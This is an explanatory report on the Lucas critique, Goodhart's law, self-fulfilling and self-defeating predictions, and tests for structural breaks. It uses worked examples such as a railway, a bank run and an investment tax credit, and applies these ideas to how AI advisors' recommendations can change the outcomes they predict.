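# The Lucas critique, structural breaks and models that fail because people use them: precedents for AI advisors

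## How using a model can make it wrong

In this report, a model is a set of equations or rules that links some quantities to others, such as interest rates to unemployment, a borrower's income to the chance of default, or a patient's blood tests to the chance of sepsis. People build models from past data and then use them to decide what to do. Sometimes acting on an accurate model changes how the people in the system behave, so the model is no longer accurate.

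Economists know the problem best through the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's 1976 argument against the models that governments then used to plan inflation and employment. Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, describes it as a criticism of policy advice that ignores how people's best decisions change when policy changes. Similar problems have occurred in option pricing, lending, bank risk measurement and quantitative trading. They may now occur with AI advisors, which are AI systems, such as language models or clinical risk scores, whose output people use to decide what to do.

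### Forecasting and policy evaluation

Much of the difficulty comes from using the same model to forecast what will happen if things go on as they are and to evaluate policies, which requires predicting what will happen if somebody acts differently.

Suppose a railway's inspectors check passengers on one journey in ten, and years of records show that 1 percent of passengers travel without a ticket. A manager who predicts that 1 percent will dodge the fare next month will be right. Now the manager proposes to save on wages by cutting the checks to one journey in fifty, and again assumes 1 percent. Nothing in the records contradicts this, because the rate of checking never changed while the railway was collecting them. But a ticket costs 4 euros and the fine is 80 euros. At the old rate, a passenger who never buys a ticket pays an average of 8 euros in fines per journey (0.10 × 80), twice the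 fare. At the new rate, the average is 1.60 euros (0.02 × 80), less than the fare. Once passengers notice, some who used to pay will stop.

The manager's 1 percent is a very simple reduced-form model, which is a model fitted to relationships in past data without describing the choices that produced them. Comparing the fare with the expected fine is the beginning of a structural model, one built from goals, constraints and expectations that the modeller assumes will stay the same when policy changes. The blog post *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) lists the usual foundations in economics as people's tastes, the available technology and the limits on resources. A structural model can still be wrong. This one leaves out honesty and embarrassment, and it does not estimate how many passengers will stop paying. But it does predict the direction of the change, which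 the manager's 1 percent could not.

Passengers respond to the policy regime, the rule a policymaker follows over time, not to any single action. If one inspector is off sick on a Tuesday, nobody's habits change, because everyone still expects the usual checks.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas thought that forecasters' models were good at short-term forecasting and likely to get better, but that the features behind that success "are unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation". The models did well partly because forecasters kept refitting the equations and shifted the constants when recent forecasts had run too high or too low, which let a model follow a changing economy from quarter to quarter. If the railway measured fare dodging afresh every month after the cut, its forecasts for the following month would soon be good again, but they would not have helped the manager on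 the day of the decision.

### Three routes from use to failure

In the railway example, a policymaker acts on a model and people respond to the new policy. The same can happen outside government, such as when a lender uses a credit score to grant loans. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes customers who change their finances to suit the score until it no longer works.

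A model can also fail without any policymaker's involvement, because many users act on it at once. Suppose a travel guide recommends a quiet beach after a careful count showed that about 50 people come on a summer Saturday and that there is room for 200 before it feels crowded. If 300 readers then come on the same Saturday, there will be 350 people on the beach, even though none of the readers tried to game the guide and all of them wanted a quiet beach. Banks had a similar but costlier problem with value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period, when the same measure prompted many of them to sell together.

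Finally, a published forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If pollsters announce that a candidate is almost certain to win, some of that candidate's supporters may stay at home simply because they believe the forecast, which narrows the margin. According to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), the price estimates published by the property company Zillow directly affect what houses sell for. The paper treats deploying such a model as a causal intervention. Forecasting is therefore not always the safe half of the distinction above, because publishing a forecast is itself an action.

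The routes overlap. A travel guide is also a kind of published forecast, and a lender's customers may react both to the lender's decisions and to a score they have read about. The routes are worth telling apart because each depends on different people changing their behaviour: those subject to a policy, the model's own users, or anyone who hears the prediction.

### Failures that use did not cause

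Models go wrong for plenty of other reasons, and at first sight the result is the same, since the numbers stop matching.

The model may have been wrong from the start. If the guide's writer had counted heads on a rainy Tuesday, the beach would have disappointed even the first reader. Lucas expressly set this kind of error aside. He argued that the economy's true structure differs before and after a change of policy, so even a perfect estimate would have gone out of date.

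The world may also change for reasons unrelated to the model. A new bus line to the beach would fill it whether or not anyone had written a guide. Lucas noted that such unrelated changes, including new production technology, cause some of the drift in economic relationships. Statisticians call a lasting change in the relationship between variables a structural break, whatever the cause, so the term covers both the bus line and the guide.

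The last lookalike is a rare event missing from the data. Suppose an insurer has 30 years of records for a river that has a destructive flood once in 100 years on average. The chance that the records contain no such flood is 0.99^30, or about 74 percent. When the flood comes, the insurer's model fails badly, but the river has not changed and the insurer's policies did not cause the flood.

Using a model caused a failure if the failure would not have happened had nobody used the model. Researchers can seldom determine this directly from history, because they cannot rerun the same years without the model. The next best method is to compare people who knew of a prediction with people who did not, or a relationship that someone tried to exploit with similar ones left alone.

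### Predictions that fulfil or defeat themselves

The sociologist Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, coined the term in his title for an initially false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He gave the example of an invented bank in 1932, solvent and well run. A rumour of insolvency spreads, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Merton contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not influence its orbit. He was most troubled that the person who spread the rumour can afterwards cite the bank's closure as proof of having been right from the start.

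The opposite is a self-defeating prediction, which fails to come true because people hear it and change what they do. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy". According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can negate themselves.

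*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) offers a simple formula for each case. Write p for the probability that an event would have had without any forecast, and q for the probability that the forecaster publishes. In the self-fulfilling case the new probability is

αq + (1 − α)p,

where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the forecast pulls the outcome towards itself. Say that high inflation has a probability of 0.2, that a forecaster publishes 0.6, and that α is 0.5. Firms and workers raise prices and wages in anticipation, and the probability climbs to 0.4. The forecaster's error has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.2 although the forecast was no better than before.

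For the self-defeating case, the formula pulls the probability of the outcome towards one half, and the pull is stronger the more confident the forecast is. The strength of the pull is s = 4(q − 0.5)², which is 0 for a forecast of one half and 1 for a forecast of certainty, and the new probability is 0.5s + (1 − s)p. If a candidate's true chance of winning is 0.95 and a pollster publishes that figure, s is 0.81 and the chance falls to about 0.59, so publishing the correct forecast makes it wrong. Both formulas are assumptions about how people might react, not measurements of voters or wage bargainers, but they show that comparing forecasts with outcomes exposes self-defeating forecasts, because they miss, while self-fulfilling forecasts appear accurate.

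For that reason sociologists look for another kind of evidence. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) proposes a test. Suppose a teacher believes a pupil is gifted and the pupil then does well. The belief helped cause the result, rather than merely reflecting the pupil's talent, if the pupil would have done worse had the teacher believed otherwise. Researchers have tried this in schools by telling teachers that randomly chosen pupils have unusual potential, then comparing those pupils with their classmates at the end of the year. In medicine they have given a painkiller openly to some patients and covertly, through a drip, to others. The drug is the same, so any difference in relief comes from knowing about it. Biggs regards such results as a lower bound on the effect of belief, partly because people in experiments expect researchers to deceive them.

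A prediction that defeats itself can still be useful. Doctors often predict an illness in order to prevent it, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out. If a timely warning keeps the patient well, the warning turns out to be inaccurate, so a model's accuracy has to be judged separately from whether it does any good.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

In the early 1970s central banks began to set monetary targets. Each chose the measure of the money supply that had moved most steadily with national income, and tried to control inflation by controlling that measure's growth. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year Charles Goodhart, who worked for many years at the Bank of England, remarked that any regularity observed in statistics tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes",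 which is the original form of Goodhart's law. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart 1984) discusses British experience after the authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971.

Goodhart's law applies to relationships that were real. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, imagines a government that notices that births follow sales of wedding rings and restricts their sale to slow population growth. The correlation is real because couples buy rings, marry and have children. But couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying, so the restriction would break the correlation with little effect on the birth rate.

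In a later account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart called his remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, but his evidence was better than that suggests. He reports that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures of money chosen as targets. The turmoil of 1973–74, with its oil shock and its property boom and bust, would not by itself explain this pattern, because it was a structural break that no central bank's target had caused and it hit every measure. Luck would not explain it either. Officials had picked whichever measure looked steadiest, and some of that steadiness was probably chance, but losing it should have made the chosen measure about as unreliable as the rest, not worse. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, cites a comparison across developed economies in which the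 targeted measure again behaved differently from the others. None of this evidence is experimental, but comparing targeted measures with untargeted ones is the right approach.

Goodhart's law does not always hold. The blog post *Two versions of Goodhart's Law* (2013) gives hand-washing as a counterexample. Hand-washing was associated with less disease before governments made rules to encourage it, and the rules did not make it useless, because soap removes germs whatever a person's reason for using it. Wedding rings, by contrast, may indicate that people have children, but they do not cause people to have them. A regularity is at risk when people can change the indicator without changing what it used to indicate.

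Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique are easy to confuse. Goodhart's law concerns indicators that become unreliable when somebody uses them for control, but it doesn't explain why. The Lucas critique explains why relationships change, whether or not anyone uses them for control: they result from people's decision rules, and the best rule depends on the policy people expect. The railway falls under the critique, because the 1 percent changed when passengers had a new calculation to make, and the manager never tried to use it to control anything. Steele finds the law more pessimistic, since economists can answer Lucas if they can build people's reactions into the model.

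Writers disagree about whether Goodhart's law generalises the Lucas critique. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of Lucas's argument and is rather more general, because officials who set a target may also change their own behaviour, or overlook manipulation, to claim success. The hand-washing post says the law does not generalise the critique at all. Some of the confusion comes from looser versions of the law. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in 1997. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that people have come to interpret the law more widely than Goodhart first formulated it.

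### Why good intentions do not exempt an AI advisor

AI advisors can fail in all three ways. A bank that lends by a machine-learned score is a policymaker acting on a model, and Hennessy (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, lists consumer credit among the uses that bring machine learning into tension with Goodhart's law. People who ask one language model similar questions are many users of the same model. A risk score that a patient or doctor sees is a forecast that can change the outcome.

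These mechanisms can operate even when the advice is sound for each person and given in good faith. Suppose that 300 people each ask a language model on Saturday morning for a quiet beach, and it names the one with 50 visitors. The answer would be right for any one of them, since one more visitor makes no difference, and it is wrong only because all 300 follow it. In the run on Merton's bank, the advice stays correct even when everyone follows it. Once the run had started, an honest adviser would have been right to tell each depositor to join the queue, although the bank closed because depositors did so.

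Good results can also mislead. If a clinical risk score flags patients correctly and doctors treat them in time, the flagged patients will do well. An analyst who then refits the score to their records without accounting for the treatment will conclude that such patients were never in much danger.

Checking the answers one at a time would not reveal the problem with the beach recommendation, because each answer is accurate when the user reads it. The developers would need to know how many people were getting the same answer that morning and how many would act on it. They might then have to send some users to a beach that is only second best for them.

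## The Lucas critique, step by step

Lucas said his 1976 paper elaborated a single syllogism. He argued that the equations of an economic model consist of the best decision rules of the people in the economy, and that those rules change when the things people have to forecast begin to behave differently. A change of policy therefore changes the equations. One family's budget shows what each step assumes.

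### The argument

Suppose a family spends 90 percent of its estimated lasting income. Its pay varies, and at first it cannot tell a lucky year from a permanent improvement, so every year it moves that estimate 40 percent of the way towards what it has just earned. (This simplifies an example that Lucas built on the work of Milton Friedman and John Muth.) If pay rises by 1,000 dollars and stays there, the family spends 360 dollars more in the first year (0.9 × 0.4 × 1,000). By the second year its estimate has risen by 640 dollars, so it spends 576 dollars more than before the raise. An economist who watches for long enough can write this pattern as an equation and forecast the family's spending well, without knowing how the family thinks.

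Lucas starts from the idea that such an equation summarises a decision rule. The 40 percent comes from how the family copes with uncertainty about its pay.

That rule depends on what the family expects. If most changes in its pay were one-off bonuses, it would do better to move only 10 percent of the way each year, and if most were promotions, perhaps 80 percent.

Expectations depend on the policy regime. Suppose the government announces that it will pay the family an extra 1,000 dollars every year from now on. A family that believes the announcement immediately spends 900 dollars more, while the equation still predicts 360. In this case the error shrinks over time, because the prediction rises towards 900. Lucas also gave cases in which the error lasts. For instance, if the government makes random payments and deductions that average zero, more of the variation in the family's income is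 temporary, so the family should react less to any one year's income for as long as the policy continues.

So the economist estimated the equation correctly, and it was right under the old regime, but it is wrong under the new one. The 0.4 changes with the policy regime, but the family still spends 90 percent of its lasting income. That 0.9 is a policy-invariant parameter, a number in a model that stays the same when the policy regime changes.

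### From θ to θ(λ)

Economists of the time usually described the economy with an equation of the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)).

Here y is the state of the economy, such as output and prices; x stands for outside influences, including policy; and ε is a random shock. θ stands for all the numbers the economist estimated from past data, such as the family's 0.4. To compare two policies, the economist put two series of future values for x into the equation and kept θ the same.

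Lucas replaced this with a pair of equations:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t)).

The upper equation is the policy rule. In it, λ stands for the numbers that describe how the policymaker behaves, such as how far a central bank raises interest rates when inflation rises by one point. η stands for unsystematic departures from the rule. The lower equation is the old one, except that θ now depends on λ.

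Changing the policy rule therefore changes both x, which the old method allowed for, and θ, which the old method treated as fixed. To evaluate a new rule, the economist has to know how θ varies with λ, but data from a single regime give the value of θ for only one λ.

### Rational expectations

To work out θ(λ), Lucas needed a theory of how expectations respond to policy. He took it from Muth's *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961), which proposed that firms' expectations are on average the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory, given the same information.

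Muth's main example was a crop that farmers plant one season and sell the next, so they have to guess the future price. Earlier models assumed that farmers used a fixed formula for guessing. Muth showed that the best formula depends on what moves the price. If the only disturbances are good or bad weather in single years, last year's price contains no information about next year's, and farmers should expect the normal price. If the disturbances are lasting, such as new techniques, farmers should use a weighted average of past prices, with the most weight on recent years. A government that changed the pattern of disturbances, say by buying up surpluses after good harvests, would change the formula farmers should use.

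He expected people to get this roughly right because someone could profit from their mistakes. If the theory predicted prices better than the firms did, somebody could make money by storing the crop or selling forecasts, until the advantage disappeared.

The hypothesis is more modest than its name suggests. Muth did not claim that business people solve equations, forecast perfectly or all agree. Their errors roughly cancel out as long as they are not strongly correlated, and he also worked out what happens when firms give recent news too much or too little weight. Lucas likewise denied assuming that people could immediately recognize what policy they were living under. Economists largely ignored Muth's paper at first, according to *Rational Expectations*, a set of lecture slides from Boston University, but it later became central to macroeconomics.

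### A tax credit that comes and goes

Lucas used the investment tax credit to show how large the resulting errors could be. The credit let American firms deduct part of the cost of new equipment from their tax bills. In 1967 Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effects of such policies with a model that treated every tax change as permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight recessions wants firms to think it is temporary, so that they invest before it ends.

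Take a machine that costs 1,000 dollars. Following Lucas, let the cost of capital, r, be 14 percent a year and let the machine wear out at a rate, δ, of 15 percent a year. A firm that buys the machine gives up 1,140 dollars in next year's money, and after a year it has 85 percent of a machine left, worth 850 dollars. The year's use has cost 290 dollars. In Lucas's model, the amount of capital that firms want falls in a straight line as this cost rises, so a change in cost twice as large has twice the effect on the capital they want. (The tax on profits multiplies all the changes below by the same factor, so it does not affect their ratios.)

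With a 10 percent credit, the firm pays 900 dollars, or 1,026 in next year's money. The value of the remaining 85 percent depends on whether the credit will still exist, because nobody will pay the old price for used equipment if new equipment is discounted. If firms believe the credit is permanent, the remainder is worth 765 dollars and the year's use costs 261. If they are sure the credit is about to end, the remainder is worth 850 dollars and the year's use costs 176.

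Expectations also matter in years without the credit. If a firm pays full price for a machine today, the credit may return next year and let its competitors buy the same machine for less, which would lower the value of the firm's own. That possible loss is part of the cost of investing now.

| What firms expect | Yearly cost, credit off | Yearly cost, credit on | Difference | Ratio to the permanent case |
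|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once introduced, the credit is permanent | $290 | $261 | $29 | 1 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | $307 | $176 | $131 | about 4.5 |
| On every other year | $375 | $176 | $199 | about 7 |

The general formula is short. Let q be the probability that the credit appears next year if it is off now, and p the probability that it continues if it is on. For each dollar of credit, the difference in yearly cost between "off" and "on" is

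1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ).

With a permanent credit, which the standard estimate assumed, q is 0 and p is 1, so the formula reduces to r + δ, or 0.29. With a credit every other year, q is 1 and p is 0, so the formula gives 2 + r − δ, or 1.99, which is about 7 times the permanent-credit value. If the credit stays off for an average of five years and then lasts one year, q is 1/5 and p is 0. The formula then gives 1.14 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 1.31, or about 4.5 times the permanent-credit value.

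Here the standard model underestimated what the policy could do, whereas most people associate the critique with models that overestimate a policy's effects.

Lucas offered these as orders of magnitude. He assumed that firms adjust their capital fully within a year, and he thought a more realistic delay would lower the 4.5 somewhat. The ratios compare years with and without the credit in an economy where firms are used to it coming and going, so they do not measure the effect of introducing it for the first time. To estimate the effect of the actual 1962 credit, one would have to know what rule firms believed the government was following. Lucas thought this difficult or perhaps impossible to work out, because the policy was new.

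### The Phillips curve

The critique became famous through the example of the Phillips curve, a relationship in which inflation is higher when unemployment is lower. In 1958 A. W. Phillips fitted a curve to British wages and unemployment between 1861 and 1913 and found that later data lay close to it. He used the curve to estimate the unemployment rate that would accompany stable prices, but Vansteenberghe (2026) points out in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* that he called his conclusions tentative. Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow helped bring the trade-off into policy debate in 1960. By the early 1970s most of the large forecasting models included such a trade-off, and Lucas complained that simulations with those models had led people to take the case for permanent inflation more seriously than they had for decades.

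Historians dispute how widely economists believed this. Vansteenberghe cites James Forder's view that the familiar story, in which the profession treated the curve as a menu of choices until critics refuted it, is a later invention. Still, the models contained the equations and predicted lower unemployment when run with higher inflation.

Friedman and Edmund Phelps had objected in the late 1960s that the trade-off would not last. They argued that inflation reduces unemployment only while it takes people by surprise, after which unemployment returns to a "natural rate" that does not depend on inflation. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together. Lucas observed that the estimated curves had roughly predicted the first phase of that inflation but not the later shift in the curve. This does not show that policy caused the shift, since oil prices and much else changed in the same years.

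Lucas's model shows how the curve can be real and still be useless for policy. Imagine bakers in many towns. Each sees the price of bread in his own town but not the general price level. When his price is higher than he expected, he has reason to bake more if local demand has risen, but not if prices have risen everywhere. He has to guess how much of the surprise is local.

Let τ² be the variance of local price movements and σ² the variance of the general price level around what people expected. The best guess is that a fraction

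θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²)

of the surprise is local. (Lucas reuses the letter here for a single number.) Let β measure how much output rises for each percent by which a baker believes his price has outrun the general level. Averaged over all the towns, output differs from normal by

θβ(p − p̄),

where p is the general price level and p̄ is the level people expected, both in logarithms, so that the difference is roughly a percentage.

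Suppose τ² is 4 and σ² is 1. Then θ is 4/5, and the slope is 0.8β. A baker whose price is 5 percent above what he expected attributes 4 points of the gap to local demand. Now suppose the government tries to exploit the relationship with unpredictable bursts of spending, and σ² rises to 12. Then θ falls to 4/16, and the slope is 0.25β. The baker now attributes only 1.25 points of the same 5 percent gap to local demand. Lucas expected β and τ² to be reasonably stable, because β reflects technology and tastes, and he saw no reason for τ² to vary systematically with demand policy. But σ² depends on policy, so θ does too.

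Steady inflation fails for a simpler reason. Let β be 0.5 and θ be 0.8, so that the slope is 0.4, and suppose people have come to expect inflation of 2 percent. Then output exceeds normal by

0.4 × (inflation − 2) percent.

An economist will find this relationship in the data and may conclude that 7 percent inflation would raise output by 2 percent. It does in the first year, if nobody expects it. Once people expect 7 percent, the gain is 0.4 × (7 − 7), or zero, and the country is left with higher inflation and normal output. The slope hasn't changed, but the economist mistook expected inflation of 2 percent for a constant, and it rose to 7.

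Economists had tried to test the Friedman–Phelps view by adding past inflation to the equation and summing the coefficients. They took a positive sum to mean that permanently higher inflation would permanently raise output. Lucas showed that this test could not settle the matter. If half of each year's inflation carries over into the next, and people know it, the fitted equation will have a coefficient of 0.4 on this year's inflation and −0.2 on last year's. The sum is 0.2, which implies a lasting gain of 1 percent in output from five extra points of inflation. The true gain is still zero, because a policy that raises average inflation also raises the inflation people expect. Thomas Sargent had made a similar point in 1971.

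Glasner (2013), in *The Lucas Critique Revisited*, objects that the example has only one good and allows only one kind of mistake, confusion about the general price level. He argues that drawing a conclusion from such a special case is like proving something about all triangles by using an equilateral one. He suspects that a model in which a rise in supply in one market raises demand in others might behave differently, though he did not build one. This is a good objection to using the model to prove that no real economy has a lasting trade-off. It is a much weaker objection to the critique itself, because one example is enough to show that a stable, well-fitting curve does not guarantee a usable trade-off.

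### Why good forecasts are weak evidence about policy

If θ were fixed, accurate short-term forecasts would be good evidence for a model's policy advice, because both would rest on the same well-estimated numbers. Lucas thought the forecasters' habits showed that θ was not fixed. Besides adjusting their equations after recent errors, they mostly ignored data from before 1947, although annual figures for 1929–46 were easy to get. Ignoring those figures made no sense under the official theory, because more observations should always sharpen the estimates, and years that extreme should help most.

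Lucas thought that Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had better described what forecasters did, by letting θ drift by a small random step each period. If one of the numbers in θ moves by about 0.01 each quarter, next quarter's value is uncertain by about 0.01, which hardly matters. Random steps accumulate with the square root of time, so the uncertainty reaches about 0.1 after 100 quarters and keeps growing without limit. A forecaster who re-estimates the number every quarter can therefore predict the next few quarters very well and still know almost nothing about a policy's long-run effect.

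Two models may fit the past equally well but predict different effects from a new policy. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) restates the critique as a problem of separating the economy's behaviour from the policymaker's. Suppose that next year's inflation is A times this year's plus B times the interest rate, all measured from their normal levels, and that the central bank always sets the interest rate at F times inflation. Next year's inflation is then (A + BF) times this year's, and the bank can estimate only this combined number from the data. If F is 0.4, an economy with A = 0.9 and B = −0.5 has a combined number of 0.7, and so does one with A = 1.1 and B = −1. If the bank doubles its response to 0.8, the number falls to 0.5 in the first economy and to 0.3 in the second. The bank could not have predicted which from data on the old regime, however long the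 record, unless it had sometimes departed from its rule.

Some policymakers hoped that θ would change slowly enough for the models to remain useful for a few quarters. Lucas replied that θ can jump. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, families know that their long-term income has barely fallen, so they keep spending and immediately use a larger share of their after-tax income. Where θ changes slowly, as with the Phillips curve, the policy is still responsible for the later harm, even if that harm falls outside the forecast period.

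### Announced rules

Lucas concluded that economists could evaluate policy rules that people know and understand, but not a series of surprises. Policymakers who want to predict how citizens will react, he wrote, "must take the latter into their confidence". If a government changes course without explanation, people discover the new pattern gradually and may at first mistake it for extra noise, so nobody can say in advance how they will respond. If the government announces a rule and people understand it, they and the economist are at least trying to forecast the same thing.

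Lucas said he had no proof that rules lead to better results than the judgement of able officials. He argued that nobody could show from evidence that such judgement was better, because only rules permit a quantitative comparison. People also have to believe an announcement. The family that received 1,000 dollars a year would have been right to save most of the money if it thought the next government would cancel the payments.

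The critique soon became part of a larger dispute. At a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston conference in 1978, Lucas and Sargent relied on it in part to attack the Keynesian models then in use. The blog post *Lucas and Sargent on Optimization and Equilibrium in Macroeconomics* recounts the attack.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Lucas wrote that almost everything in his paper was at least implicit in the work of Friedman, Muth and, much earlier, Frank Knight. He also credited Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen, two founders of econometrics, with anticipating most of his criticisms.

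The idea also has a close precursor in "autonomy", a term the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo took from his compatriot Ragnar Frisch. In his 1944 doctoral thesis, Haavelmo asked readers to imagine recording a car's top speed on a flat, dry road for each position of the accelerator. The table might be very accurate, and good enough for driving at a chosen speed. But it would not explain how the car works, and it could fail as soon as any part of the car changed, while the laws of friction and heat would still hold. For Haavelmo, a relationship was more autonomous if it survived a wider range of changes. He thought that finding such relationships took factual knowledge and intuition as well as mathematics.

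Haavelmo and Marschak both saw that this matters more for some purposes than for others. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Haavelmo contrasted astronomy with planning, and Marschak contrasted the inferences of a meteorologist, who only forecasts, with those of an engineer, who intervenes. Marschak also pointed out that a policy question often requires only certain combinations of the parameters, so the economist need not estimate each one separately. Economists now call this Marschak's maxim.

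Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, traces the phrase "policy invariant parameters" to the Cowles Commission, an American research group that promoted mathematical economics. Marschak worked with the group. Lucas added a specific reason for parameters to move, which is that people revise their expectations when policy changes, and he calculated how far the parameters might move.

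### If people do not optimise

The critique's conclusion holds as long as the way people respond depends on the policy regime, whatever the reason. Many readers reject the critique because it describes people as making the best possible decisions, when real people follow habits, copy their neighbours and ignore things, but the conclusion doesn't require that assumption.

Suppose that workers ignore inflation while it is below 3 percent because nobody around them talks about it. Above 3 percent, workers start to discuss it and demand raises that match last year's inflation. None of them has calculated anything. Yet an economist with data from a period of low inflation will find that past inflation has no effect on wages, and a government that relies on this finding and pushes inflation to 7 percent will be disappointed in the same way as before. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning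 in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) similarly treats unstable parameters as a problem for any statistical model of economic behaviour, even when the instability has nothing to do with expectations about an announced policy.

Without assuming optimisation, though, the economist cannot predict the new behaviour. Lucas could calculate the ratio of 4.5 because he assumed that firms would do what was profitable. Someone who knows only that workers respond differently when inflation is high cannot say where the threshold lies until inflation crosses it. Dropping the assumption therefore weakens Lucas's proposed remedy, which was to work out θ(λ), more than it weakens his criticism.

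Some habits don't change with policy. If workers always demanded raises that matched last year's inflation, whatever the policy, an equation that included last year's inflation would still hold after a policy change. Lucas's statement that any change in policy will alter the structure of a model is therefore too strong as a claim about actual people, and the size of the effect has to be measured. Vansteenberghe reports that Glenn Rudebusch found the critique modestly important for models of monetary policy, but that Jesper Lindé argued the usual test cannot detect the problem in samples as small as those economists have.

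## Structural breaks: detecting a change and finding its cause

How much the Lucas critique matters in practice depends on whether relationships in real data have changed when policy did. To find out, economists look for structural breaks. In an equation such as

inflation = a + b × unemployment + random error,

a break means that a or b has one value up to some date and another value afterwards. An economist sees only noisy data, so she has to decide whether a change in her estimates is more than chance. Even if it is, she still has to work out what caused it.

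### Tests for a break

The oldest standard method is the Chow test, which Gregory Chow proposed in 1960 for a break at a known date. Suppose the economist has 40 quarters of data and suspects that the relationship changed after the twentieth. She fits one line to all 40 quarters, then a separate line to each half. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so she needs to know whether they fit better by more than luck would explain. If the squared errors add up to 120 with one line and 96 with two, the test statistic is

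F = [(120 − 96)/2] / [96/(40 − 4)] = 12/2.67 = 4.5.

The top of the fraction is the improvement divided by two, because the second line adds two numbers to estimate, its own a and b. The bottom is the average squared error that remains. If nothing had changed, F would exceed about 3.3 only 5 percent of the time, so she concludes there was a break.

That conclusion is sound only if she chose the date without looking at the data. If she tries many dates and reports the one with the strongest result, she will often find a "break" in a relationship that never changed. Donald Andrews solved this problem in 1993 with a test that computes the statistic at every candidate date and compares the largest with a higher threshold that allows for the search. For a single coefficient, the economist needs a t-statistic (the estimated change divided by its standard error) of about 3, compared with about 2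 when she chooses the date in advance.

The search also has to leave out dates near the ends of the data, where the period before or after the break would be too short to estimate the model. In *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) searched for a break in the Federal Reserve's behaviour using quarterly data from 1966 to 1997. They left out the first and last 25% of the sample, so they could not have dated a break to the last eight years.

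Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks. For a given number of breaks, their method finds the dates that give the smallest total squared error, and a further test checks whether one more break would improve the fit by more than chance alone would. With 128 quarters and three breaks, there are more than 300,000 combinations of dates. But those combinations all use the same 8,000 or so stretches of data, so a computer can fit each stretch once and then find the best combination.

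These tests can also give false positives. In simulations with 100 observations, Estrella and Fuhrer found that a common test, roughly equivalent to Chow's, indicated a break in 17 percent of samples that had none, compared with an intended rate of 5 percent.

### How long detection takes

Suppose a series has averaged 10 for so long that nobody doubts the figure, and that it varies randomly around that average with a standard deviation of 2. The average then rises to 11, a shift of half a standard deviation. After n new observations, the standard error of their average is 2/√n, so the expected t-statistic is

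(11 − 10)/(2/√n) = 0.5√n.

The expected t-statistic reaches 2 when n is 16. The actual t-statistic will fall below its expected value about half the time, so after 16 observations the analyst has only about an even chance of detecting the change. She needs about 32 observations for a four-in-five chance. Collecting 16 observations takes 16 days with daily data but four years with quarterly data, and collecting 32 quarterly observations takes eight years.

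These figures are optimistic. If the old average came from only 40 observations, the analyst would need 27 new observations rather than 16, because the old average would itself be uncertain. If she did not know the date of the break and needed a t-statistic of 3, she would need 36 even with a perfectly known old average. A shift half as large takes four times as long to detect.

Michael Clements and David Hendry have argued that the structural breaks that harm forecasts most are shifts in the mean, the level to which a series tends to return. Suppose inflation has averaged 2 percent and closes a fifth of its distance from that average each quarter. If the average rises to 5 percent and a forecaster doesn't notice, she will see inflation at 5 percent but predict 4.4 percent for next quarter and about 2 percent for a few years ahead. Inflation stays near 5 percent, so her forecasts are too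 low every time. If the average had stayed at 2 percent and only the speed of return had changed, some of her forecasts would have been too high and others too low, and the errors would have largely cancelled out.

Breaks are also common. In 1996 James Stock and Mark Watson tested 76 monthly American series individually and in 5,700 pairings, using one series to forecast the other, and found widespread instability. Such frequent breaks make it harder to attribute any particular one to policy. If a relationship breaks once a decade on average for unrelated reasons, there is an 18 percent chance of a break within a year before or after a policy change.

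### Super-exogeneity: did policy cause the break?

Economists usually connect a break to policy by examining two equations together. The first describes what the policymaker does, such as how a central bank sets interest rates. The second describes how people respond, such as how much money they hold at given interest rates and incomes. If the second equation stays the same when the first changes, economists call the policy variable super-exogenous for the second equation and can use that equation to evaluate a new policy.

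To test for this, the economist looks for dates at which the policy equation broke, then checks whether the behavioural equation broke at the same dates. She often does this by adding variables that mark the policy changes and seeing whether they improve the fit. On the railway in the earlier example, the policy equation breaks when the manager cuts ticket checks from one journey in ten to one in fifty. If fare dodging stays at 1 percent, the manager's figure passes the test. If it jumps to 5 percent, the figure fails and the Lucas critique applies to it.

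The test can mislead in both directions. If fares doubled in the same month that checks were cut, a jump in fare dodging would not show what the cut did. If dodging does not rise, passengers may be honest, or they may not have noticed yet that the inspectors have gone. The test is also impossible to run if the manager never changes the rate of checking.

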